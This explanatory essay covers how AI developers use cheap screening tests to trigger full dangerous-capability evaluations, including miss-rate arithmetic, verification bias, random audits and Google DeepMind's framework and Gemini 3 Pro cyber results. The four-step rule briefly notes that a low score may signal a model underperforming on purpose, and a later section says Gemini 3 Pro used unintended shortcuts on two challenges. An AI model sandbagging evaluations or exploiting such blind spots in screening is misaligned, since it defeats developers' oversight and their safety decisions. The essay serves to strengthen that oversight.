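# Cheap Screening Tests That Trigger Full Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models

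## What the cheap and the expensive tests are, and why they are combined

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or give someone the means to do so. Developers of the most advanced models run these evaluations before release and sometimes during training, and the results help them decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. The most thorough evaluations take weeks and can cost millions of dollars. Because they have many versions of a model to check, some developers run a cheap automated test on most versions and reserve the expensive test for those with worrying scores. Whether this is safe depends on how often the cheap test misses a model that the expensive one would have caught.

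These evaluations cover fairly few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. In biology, much of the worry is that a model could coach someone with little training through laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the worry is increasingly that a model could carry out attacks alone. Autonomous AI research is a more indirect danger, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability.

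A model can be good at a subject without being dangerous in it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, does not supply the centrifuges. Developers therefore try to write down in advance a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. No exam measures that ability directly, which is a problem for cheap tests.

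### The range of tests, from cheapest to dearest

The cheapest measure is the training loss, which training already produces. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers can track perplexity on scientific text throughout training at almost no extra cost, but predicting virology papers well is a very different task from growing a virus.

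The next kind of test is a set of multiple-choice questions, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which asks about knowledge that might interest someone planning biological, chemical or cyber misuse. Running such a set costs relatively little. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a site that hosts AI models, reports that HELM, a broad Stanford collection of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model in 2022. Researchers have since cut one 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Writing good questions costs much more. METR (2026), a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million to build, and that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million.

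In a short auto-graded task, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. The standard form in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string. The cost of running such tasks depends heavily on the model and its settings. In figures that Hugging Face collected, one pass through SciCode, a set of 338 small scientific coding problems, cost from 12 cents to $625.

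Evaluation costs rise quickly with long tasks. In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools such as a command line to work through many steps, reading files, running commands and revising its approach when something fails. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model must steal data from a protected database in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the testers run it five times with up to 100 million tokens. At the input prices Hugging Face lists for a cheap and an expensive model, 100 million tokens cost between $10 and $1,500, not counting the higher price of output tokens or any discount for repeated text. In PaperBench, a test of AI research, the model must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which costs about $9,500 a pass.

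Staff time matters at least as much as the computing bill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the work of measuring how long a software task a model can manage. Staff first tune the tools and prompts on a small practice set, then launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs take a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to read suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

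In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. For example, a virologist might try to make a pathogen with the model's help, in a role-play, and judge whether its answers would really have helped. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that such assessments, which usually combine automated tests with expert review, take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold of concern.

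The most expensive test is the uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. According to METR, whose staff helped run the trial, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

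In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm autonomously, designed so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. The 2026 prices above are far lower, but each covers a single test, while METR's budget covers a whole protocol, including elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes of human work to more than a week, and tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level before. Adding the model's success rates at each level gives a number *L*, and the model's "horizon" is 4 to the power *L*, in minutes. A model that scores 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the rest has an *L* of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

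### Why one training run yields so many models to test

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers regularly save versions of it, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from a crash or go back to an earlier version. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how abilities develop. Hugging Face notes that evaluating that many versions can cost more than training them did. Running PaperBench once on each of 154 checkpoints would cost about $1.5 million, and that would cover only one test in one area of danger. Later training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, adds more versions.

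Many of these checkpoints couldn't complete the expensive tests anyway. After the first phase of training, a model can continue text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions reliably, call a tool in the required format or keep at a task for hundreds of steps. It will probably score zero on a simulated network attack, and that score says almost nothing about what it could do after a few weeks of fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even ordinary question sets may be uninformative this early. The earliest warnings therefore have to come from loss and from multiple-choice questions for which a tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer, although these are the least direct measures of dangerous capabilities.

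Efforts to make the expensive tests cheaper have worked poorly so far. Researchers have shrunk static question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 by choosing questions well, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. But the best comparable saving for agentic tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each item is a long run whose result depends partly on luck. Developers therefore still have a cheap test and an expensive one, and must decide how to divide the work between them.

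### The two-tier rule

From here on, "screen" means the cheap test and "full evaluation" means the expensive assessment it can trigger. The rule that combines them has four steps.

1. Before testing, the developer fixes the capability threshold, chooses a screen and sets a trigger score, the screen result at which it will run the full evaluation.
2. The developer runs the screen on a checkpoint, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget each time.
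3. If the score is below the trigger, testing stops there until the next scheduled screen. If it is at or above the trigger, the developer escalates to the full evaluation. A strangely low score also deserves a look, since it may mean a broken test or a model that is underperforming on purpose.
4. On the strength of the full evaluation the developer decides: carry on as before, add safeguards, or hold the model back.

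The trigger score has to be well below the point of danger. As an invented example, suppose experts agree that no model scoring under 70% on a virology test could be over the capability threshold, that models gain at most 8 points between screens, and that better prompting could add 5. The trigger should then be 70 − 8 − 5 = 57%. The gap is the safety buffer, and it mainly allows for growth between tests. Developers often measure that growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and screen again each time it has risen by some multiple.

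The 70% is the weakest part of this calculation, because the trigger score is a guess unless we know how scores on the screen relate to results on the full evaluation. METR's 2024 protocol listed cheaper tests "with an approximately known relationship to the full evaluations" as work still to do.

A screen can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a model that the screen flags but the full evaluation finds to be below the threshold. It wastes time and money, and the developer learns of the mistake within weeks. A miss is a model that the screen passes although the full evaluation would have found the dangerous capability. Nobody learns of a miss, because models that pass the screen don't get the full evaluation. This makes sensitivity, the share of truly dangerous models that the screen flags, much harder to measure than the number of false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum advises erring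 on the side of sending too many models on to the full evaluation. That seems right, though it only reduces the number of misses by an unknown amount.

Starting with a short screening test has also worked well outside safety work. Flash-HELM ranks models roughly on a few questions, then uses the remaining budget to test the top candidates. In safety testing, the main risk is that the screening test wrongly dismisses a dangerous model, which is a far more serious error than misplacing a mediocre model on a leaderboard.

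### Ruling danger out and noticing change

Developers use screens to answer two different questions, and it is easy to run them together.

Sometimes the aim is to rule danger out by showing that the model's absolute score on the screen is too low for it to plausibly be over the threshold. METR's 2024 protocol uses this kind of argument, though with a full evaluation rather than a screen. METR judged that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Such arguments stop working as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports about 12 hours on a similar but not identical measure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In biology, METR writes, companies could until recently point to scores below those of human experts, but models no longer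 score below experts on most such tests.

Tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Grey and Segerie (2025) stress in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods. A model may score low because the testers did not do enough to elicit the capability. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have been wrongly reassured.

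At other times, a developer has already put one model through a full evaluation and uses the screen to decide whether a newer checkpoint is different enough to need its own. The screen only has to detect a difference in scores, so it is useful even when nobody can say what score would be dangerous. However, the developer must compare the new checkpoint with the last model that had a full evaluation. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, ten successive gains of two points will add up to twenty points unnoticed.

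A screen no longer works for this use once it is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test can't separate them. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough for chance to explain the differences. A saturated screen shows no change even when the models have changed a lot. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while its scores on the old questions stay flat or fall. Some developers therefore also set a time limit after which they run the full evaluation regardless of the screen's results.

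METR has proposed an arrangement of this kind for biology, with laboratory trials about every six months and question sets for models released in between. Under the proposal, the developer must be able to tighten safeguards after release if a later trial finds that a model is dangerous. A developer can't do that once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

### The full evaluation has to come first

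An easy screening test is a sensible choice while a model is far from the threshold. Models reach its trigger sooner, and it is often more informative than a hard test on which every model scores zero. Weak elicitation is also tolerable if the safety buffer is wide enough to cover what better elicitation would add. Both are acceptable only if the full evaluation is ready to run before any model reaches the danger level.

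The condition is hard to meet. According to METR, developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and release, and the laboratory trial took more than a year to set up and run. A developer that starts designing its full evaluation only when the screen triggers it must hold the model back until the evaluation is finished, treat the model as dangerous without having checked, or release a model that its own screen has flagged.

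## How a screen's accuracy becomes a miss rate: a worked example

Even when the full evaluation is ready to run, a developer needs to know how often its screen will pass a model that the full evaluation would have caught. Suppose a developer has 40 checkpoints, a screen that costs $200 per run, and a full evaluation that costs $100,000 per run. Fully evaluating all 40 would cost $4 million. Screening all 40 would cost $8,000, and fully evaluating the 8 with the highest scores would cost $800,000, for a total of $808,000. The developer would save about 80% but would have only screening results for the other 32 checkpoints.

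### From correlation to miss rate

Suppose also that 4 of the 40 checkpoints, the top 10% on the full evaluation, are over the capability threshold. The number of those four that are among the 8 flagged depends on the correlation between the two tests, *r*. *r* is 0 if the screen score is no guide to the full result and 1 if it predicts the full result exactly. Researchers have measured such correlations for some AI tasks, but the values here are assumptions.

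The calculation also needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed, usually that they are jointly normal. This means that each set of scores follows a bell curve, and a plot of one set against the other forms an oval cloud that gets thinner as *r* rises. The results are only a rough guide, because the scores of real checkpoints from one run tend to climb rather than scatter around an average.

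In standard deviations above the average, the danger line on the full evaluation is at 1.28 and the trigger score on the screen is at 0.84, because 10% and 20% of a bell curve lie above those points. Take a checkpoint exactly on the danger line when *r* is 0.7. Its expected screen score is 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90, and its actual score will vary around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71. The trigger falls almost in the middle of that spread, so the screen flags such a checkpoint only 53% of the time. It would flag a far more dangerous checkpoint, at 2.5 on the full evaluation, about 90% of the time. The miss rate is the average chance of a pass over all the dangerous checkpoints:

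miss rate = (1 / 0.10) × ∫ φ(*y*) Φ((0.84 − *r y*) / √(1 − *r*²)) d*y*, with *y* running from 1.28 to infinity

Here *y* is the score on the full evaluation, φ(*y*) is the height of the bell curve at *y*, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The miss rate is about 9% at a correlation of 0.9, 31% at 0.7 and 49% at 0.5. A screen that flagged checkpoints at random would miss 80%. At a correlation of 0.5, the screen misses about two of the four dangerous checkpoints, even though it flags twice as many checkpoints as there are dangerous ones.

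*The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) gives tables for hiring tests that can be used to check these figures. The tables list the share of people hired who turn out to be satisfactory. That share is 0.35 when 10% of applicants are satisfactory, the employer hires the top 20%, and the correlation is 0.7. Multiplying by 0.20 and dividing by 0.10 gives a sensitivity of 0.70, or a miss rate of 30%, which agrees with the 31% figure apart from rounding.

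Taylor and Russell wanted to defend tests with modest correlations. In their main example, half the applicants are satisfactory, the correlation is 0.5, and an employer who hires the top 30% gets a staff that is 74% satisfactory. But that employer also turns away 56% of the satisfactory applicants. An employer with plenty of applicants can accept that. In safety testing, the equivalent of turning away a satisfactory applicant is clearing a dangerous model, so a correlation that is respectable in hiring can be poor here.

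### Lowering the trigger score

The developer can reduce misses by lowering the trigger and paying for more full evaluations. The costs and average results for the invented case are as follows.

| Checkpoints flagged | Total cost | Misses at *r* = 0.9 | Misses at *r* = 0.7 | Misses at *r* = 0.5 | False alarms at *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $808,000 | 9% | 31% | 49% | 5.2 |
| 12 | $1,208,000 | 2% | 18% | 35% | 8.7 |
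| 16 | $1,608,000 | under 1% | 10% | 24% | 12.4 |
| 24 | $2,408,000 | under 1% | 3% | 10% | 20.1 |

Each time the threshold is lowered, fewer additional dangerous checkpoints are found. At a correlation of 0.7, going from 8 flagged checkpoints to 12 costs $400,000 and finds, on average, 0.5 more dangerous checkpoints. Spending another $400,000 finds about 0.33 more.

Improving the screen can be a better use of money than running more full evaluations. To keep misses to about 10%, the developer must flag 24 checkpoints if the screen's correlation is 0.5, but only 8 if it is 0.9. The difference is $1.6 million on a single training run, four times what METR estimates it cost to build the Virology Capabilities Test.

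Improving the full evaluation doesn't help catch dangerous models that the screen misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medical tests done in sequence, where a false negative on the first test means the second is never used. If the full evaluation is also imperfect, it will miss some of the dangerous models that the screen flags. Under the standard formula for two tests in series, which *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* sets out for tropical diseases, the sensitivities multiply. If a screen flags 69% of dangerous models and the full evaluation recognises 90% of those, together they find 62%.

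The second test is good at removing false alarms. In *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* (2025), adding an expensive test after a cheap one cut the false alarm rate among people without cancer from 9.0% to 0.7%. The share of cancers found also fell, from 49.9% to 39.9%.

### A correlation among all models and among similar ones

A correlation depends on which models it was measured on. Suppose a developer reads that a screen correlates at 0.9 with the full evaluation across models ranging from small, old ones to the latest. Almost any test would do well in such a group, because the largest models beat the smallest at nearly everything. The developer's own 40 checkpoints differ much less in ability, but the screen's errors are just as large, so the correlation among them is lower. Statisticians call this range restriction.

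The psychologist Robert Thorndike's formula gives the size of the drop:

restricted correlation = *u r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² *r*²)

where *u* is the spread of screen scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one. If the 40 checkpoints are half as spread out as the models in the published figure, 0.9 falls to 0.72. The expected miss rate goes from 9% to about 29%, with no change in the screen or the trigger rule.

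Even this may be too optimistic. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (2016) notes that the formula requires a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, and a screen close to saturation meets neither condition. The useful figure for a developer is the correlation among models near the capability threshold, but there have been few such models.

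A developer can also make the opposite mistake and throw away a useful screen. If it runs the full evaluation only on flagged checkpoints, it has both scores only for those, and may calculate the correlation from them alone. Among the top 20% on the screen, a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.42, and one of 0.5 shrinks to 0.26. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (2017) reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge entrance exams by how well they rank the students who got in.

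### Why more screening does not average the errors away

Repeating a weak screen on successive checkpoints of one training run helps less than it would if the misses were independent. If each screen independently missed 31% of dangerous models, three in a row would all miss the same danger only 3% of the time. But the checkpoints have the same architecture and mostly the same training data, and the screen uses the same questions each time. If those questions test recall while the model's dangerous strength is in fixing failed experiments, the screen will underrate every checkpoint in the run.

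Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors were independent, the pair should have caught 99%, but the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the pair still caught 90%. Ten cancers is a very small sample, but the repeated error is what one would expect if, say, that tumour did not bleed.

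In the invented case, suppose that four-fifths of the screen's error variance comes from a blind spot that is fixed for the run, and the rest is random. Averaging an unlimited number of repeat screens removes only the random part, which raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.74 and lowers the miss rate from 31% to about 27%. Adding a second screen of a different kind could lower the miss rate much more. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (2022) similarly recommends confirming a positive medical result with a different test, since repeating the same one under the same conditions may not add an independent observation.

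### Misses as delays, and the size of the safety buffer

Screening during training has one big advantage over screening a fixed set of people. The model usually keeps improving, so if the screen misses a dangerous checkpoint today, a later checkpoint may reach the trigger in a few weeks, in which case the miss only delays the full evaluation.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this simply, placing danger on a single scale and giving the tests a detection rate at each point on it. If that rate is a constant *k* above the capability threshold, the chance that testers still haven't noticed the crossing when the AI model is a distance *x* past the threshold is *e* to the power −*kx*, and the average delay is 1/*k*. If one unit of distance is the growth between two screens and *k* is 1, the chance that the crossing is still undetected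 is 37% after one interval, 14% after two and 5% after three. With tests half as sensitive, those figures are 61%, 37% and 22%, and the average delay doubles to two intervals.

These numbers assume that each further increase in growth brings a new chance of detection, which a shared blind spot would remove. If no test is hard enough to detect danger beyond the threshold, *k* is zero there and the delay has no limit. Bova and colleagues therefore advise developers to invest in harder tests as well as ones close to the current frontier, to limit the delay. But if a screen misses the danger at the last checkpoint before release, users will already have the model by the next screen.

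Even a screen that made no errors would need a safety buffer for growth between tests. Cancer screening has the same problem. Brown and Palmer (2009), in *The Preclinical Natural History of Serous Ovarian Cancer*, simulated 1,000 tumours and a yearly test that never missed one above a chosen size. The test had to detect tumours 1.3 cm across to catch half of them before they reached an advanced stage, and 0.4 cm across, about a thirtieth of the volume, to catch 80%.

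This is because early tumours grow roughly tenfold in volume a year. A tumour just too small to detect at 1.3 cm will be about 2.8 cm at the next test, and more than half of these tumours are advanced by the time they reach 3 cm. The estimates are uncertain (for 80%, the range is 0.1 to 1.7 cm), but a longer interval or faster growth clearly requires a lower trigger.

The 57% trigger in the invented virology test described earlier left 8 points for growth between screens. Suppose the model gains 2 points a week, so those 8 points cover four weeks. If the full evaluation takes another three weeks and training continues during it, the model can gain 6 more points before anyone has the result. The trigger should then be 51%, or the developer should pause training until the result is in. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which come one step later in its process, need the same kind of margin.

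The trigger stops being useful after the first full evaluation. If a checkpoint scores 52% and the full evaluation clears it, most later checkpoints will also score above the 51% trigger, and the developer can't run the full evaluation on all of them. It has to decide how much the model can improve before it needs another full evaluation. So each full evaluation must show that the model is far enough below the capability threshold that it couldn't reach it before the next one. METR's 2024 protocol included such a margin.

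### Why the miss rate stays invisible, and what random audits can do

This arithmetic assumes a known correlation, which a developer following the two-tier rule can't measure properly because only flagged checkpoints get the full evaluation. At a correlation of 0.7, the developer in the invented case would typically find three dangerous checkpoints among the 8 flagged and miss a fourth among the 32 that passed. Its records would contain only the three that the screen flagged, so the screen's apparent sensitivity would be 100%. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer would typically find two dangerous checkpoints, and the apparent sensitivity would still be 100%.

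Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and they have studied it for decades because doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical group of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

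The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and an eighth of the 400 normal scans is 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

The corrected figure is very unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. A single patient out of 500 can therefore change the result by ten percentage points or more. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, but one missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

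The remedy is to run the full evaluation on a random sample of the models that passed the screen. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains why the method of selection matters. The correction assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced which models got the full test, and the data can't be used to check this. The assumption probably fails if engineers pick the checkpoints that look interesting or the ones they have time for, but random selection makes it true by design.

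A developer can audit a larger share of the models that score just below the trigger, where most misses should be, provided that it fixes each model's chance of selection beforehand and weights the results accordingly. These weights can be large. In *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional to HPV viral load*, a Swiss study of cervical screening, about 4% of the women who were negative on both screening tests had the full examination, so each case found among them would count for about 25 women.

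Suppose, then, that a developer audits 30 passed models and finds no danger in any of them. If a share *p* of passed models were dangerous, the chance of 30 clean audits would be (1 − *p*) to the power 30. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 10%. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of audits.)

The bound limits the share of *passed* models that are dangerous, which can be far lower than the miss rate, the share of *dangerous* models that passed. In the invented case, the screen passes 80% of models. If 9.5% of those were dangerous, the missed models would make up 7.6% of all models. The dangerous models that the screen flagged make up another 6.9%, so the miss rate would be 7.6 / (7.6 + 6.9), or 52%. Thirty clean audits, at a cost of $3 million, therefore can't rule out a screen that misses half of all dangerous models. The developer would need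 about 310 clean audits, or $31 million, to bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 10%.

The audits must also be independent. If the screen tends to fail on models from a particular training run, auditing 30 checkpoints from that run provides much less evidence than 30 independent audits would. Auditing one checkpoint from each of 30 runs would be much better, but few developers train 30 frontier models before the screen goes out of date.

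One random audit per run is still affordable, since it adds about an eighth to the $808,000 bill. Ten runs without a dangerous result would only put an upper bound of 26% on the share of passed models that are dangerous. One dangerous result would be far more informative, because it would show that the screen can miss dangerous models and give the developer a case to study to find out why.

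## Google DeepMind: three steps from benchmark change to full assessment

Google DeepMind uses screens more narrowly than the invented developer with 40 checkpoints did. It fully evaluates every new frontier model before the model's first release outside the company, whatever the model scores on cheap tests. (Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers.) It uses screens only to decide whether later versions of the same model need another full evaluation, so a screen could still miss a dangerous update to one of Google's Gemini models.

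The rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google published in April 2026. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyberattack level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Lower "tracked capability levels" cover harm that would be significant but not severe. Google calls a full evaluation a "critical capability assessment" and the tests of dangerous skills inside it "early warning evaluations".

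### From a finished training run to a full assessment

The process starts when engineers finish a round of post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Staff check some of the checkpoints from that round for a "material capability change". They consider where each one came from, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. The check adds little work because a developer needs most of those scores anyway to see whether its product has improved.

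Staff compare the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains can't add up unnoticed.

Google requires a new assessment only if a model's scores improve and it believes the gain could undermine its argument for why the model's risks are acceptable. A checkpoint that had only become much better at translation would probably not need one. The size of gain that matters depends on how far below the critical level the last assessment placed the model. A small gain in hacking skill is important in a model just under that level, even though a larger one may be harmless in a model far below it. This is a sensible way to set a new trigger after the first full evaluation, but Google gives no figure for either condition, so outsiders can't tell how large a gain it would allow without a new assessment.

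Next, staff may run shortened versions of the early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that a checkpoint is still below the critical and tracked levels. These are the first tests in the process aimed directly at dangerous skills, and they are optional. Suppose post-training made a model much better at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed but improved little else. Its general benchmark scores would barely change, and Google could end the assessment there without testing the model on virology.

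If the change looks important enough, Google runs the full assessment. Testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, and Google may bring in outside experts. The testers compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets "marginally earlier" than the critical level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Because the threshold applies to the results of the full assessment, it is not the score that triggers one.

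Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains how the alert threshold serves as a safety buffer. If a model stays below it, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable because an alert that every later model sets off gives no information. However, each time Google raises the threshold, the buffer before the critical level shrinks, and its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gives no numerical alert thresholds that readers could use to check for such increases.

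The requirement for a full assessment also applies only to external releases. That suits biology and cyberattacks, where the main worry is outside misuse, but it suits AI research less well, because a model could speed up Google's own work for months before any customer sees it. Google says that it assesses risk throughout development. It also requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the AI research levels, but someone has to test the model to know whether it has.

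In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at set intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At a hypothetical growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would take about nine months to increase sixfold, so the three-month rule would usually apply first. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical level.

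Testing on a timetable will eventually catch a dangerous change that general benchmarks don't show. Checking for benchmark changes can catch a sudden jump between scheduled tests, and it saves money when little has changed. In February 2026 Google said that it used both, testing at "a fixed cadence" and whenever it detected a large jump. Version 3.1, two months later, still mentions an assessment cycle but does not state its length, so outsiders can't work out how large the safety buffer needs to be.

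### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 of 12 challenges, then 0 of 13

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains the most detailed example of an alert. Google ran all its early warning evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro, and the cyber results crossed the alert threshold.

Google had built its cyber tests from a study of more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. Staff split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target. They then asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could automate. Separately, Google used threat intelligence and expert advice to pick out four key skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google's reasoning is that a model that can automate these skills makes serious attacks cheaper. The link between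 a test score and expected harm therefore depends on several expert estimates.

The older set of tests has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Each covers a single difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

Google had expected this set to become too easy for models and had already commissioned a harder one. Its 13 challenges simulate complete attacks, in which the model might have to scout a target, break in, map the network and break into a second machine. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google's experts concluded that the model was over the alert threshold but below the critical level, and Google kept its cyber safeguards in place.

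Google reads this as a useful false alarm, in which an easier test raised a concern and a harder one settled it. I would put less weight on the zero than Google does, because the critical level is about how much a model *helps* attackers, while the new challenges count only attacks that the model completes alone. A model that completed three stages out of four would score zero but could still save a human attacker a lot of work. Partial scores would show how close Gemini 3 Pro came. Outside testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks, which gives Google's reading some further support.

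#### What counts as solving a challenge

Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷⁵

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of getting credit, and one that succeeds on 4% has a 95% chance. A task can therefore count as solved even if the model nearly always fails it. This rule suits an early warning because a real attacker can often try again, and it lets testers detect a skill while it is still unreliable.

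The number of attempts varied between models, which makes their scores harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computing time on each problem, had 50 attempts at the hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 40% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 50 attempts, and about an 87% chance in 200.

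Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it had fewer attempts, but better tools might explain part of the gain. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool for every challenge, a tool for reading long files on Linux and a Python tool on Windows. Google also let its attempts run longer than the 40 steps allowed for earlier models.

Google accepts that changing the testing tools between models rules out a strict comparison, and says that measuring the newest model well matters more. That priority is right for judging whether a model is dangerous, but testers who want to know whether the model has changed need to keep the tools the same or rerun the old model with the new ones. Otherwise they may mistake an improvement in their methods for an improvement in the model.

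Two of the 11 solutions used shortcuts the designers had not intended. Experts read the records of those attempts and judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that Gemini 3 Pro could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google counted them. Without them the score would have been 9, still well above 6. Counting doubtful successes is the safer choice in an early warning test, where the likely harm from a mistake is an unnecessary investigation.

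Google also retired the other cyber tests in its earlier model cards because they added "little signal" beyond the key skills challenges. If scores on two tests have always risen and fallen together, dropping one test saves money and loses little information. But the scores may diverge if a new model has a different mix of strengths, and Google has not published the correlations needed to judge how much protection against blind spots it gave up. The remaining older set is also nearly saturated, with only one hard challenge unsolved.

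### Biology and chemistry: carrying results from one version to the next

In biology and chemistry, the screening tests gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, improving most on questions about cloning DNA, where the previous best model was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test showed no statistically significant change. A developer using only one of these tests would have seen a change with LAB-Bench but not with the virology test.

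Google describes the knowledge in such questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. In principle, a low score could therefore rule out danger, which is what a screen needs to do. But even if elicitation is good and the model lacks the knowledge, a user may be able to get it elsewhere.

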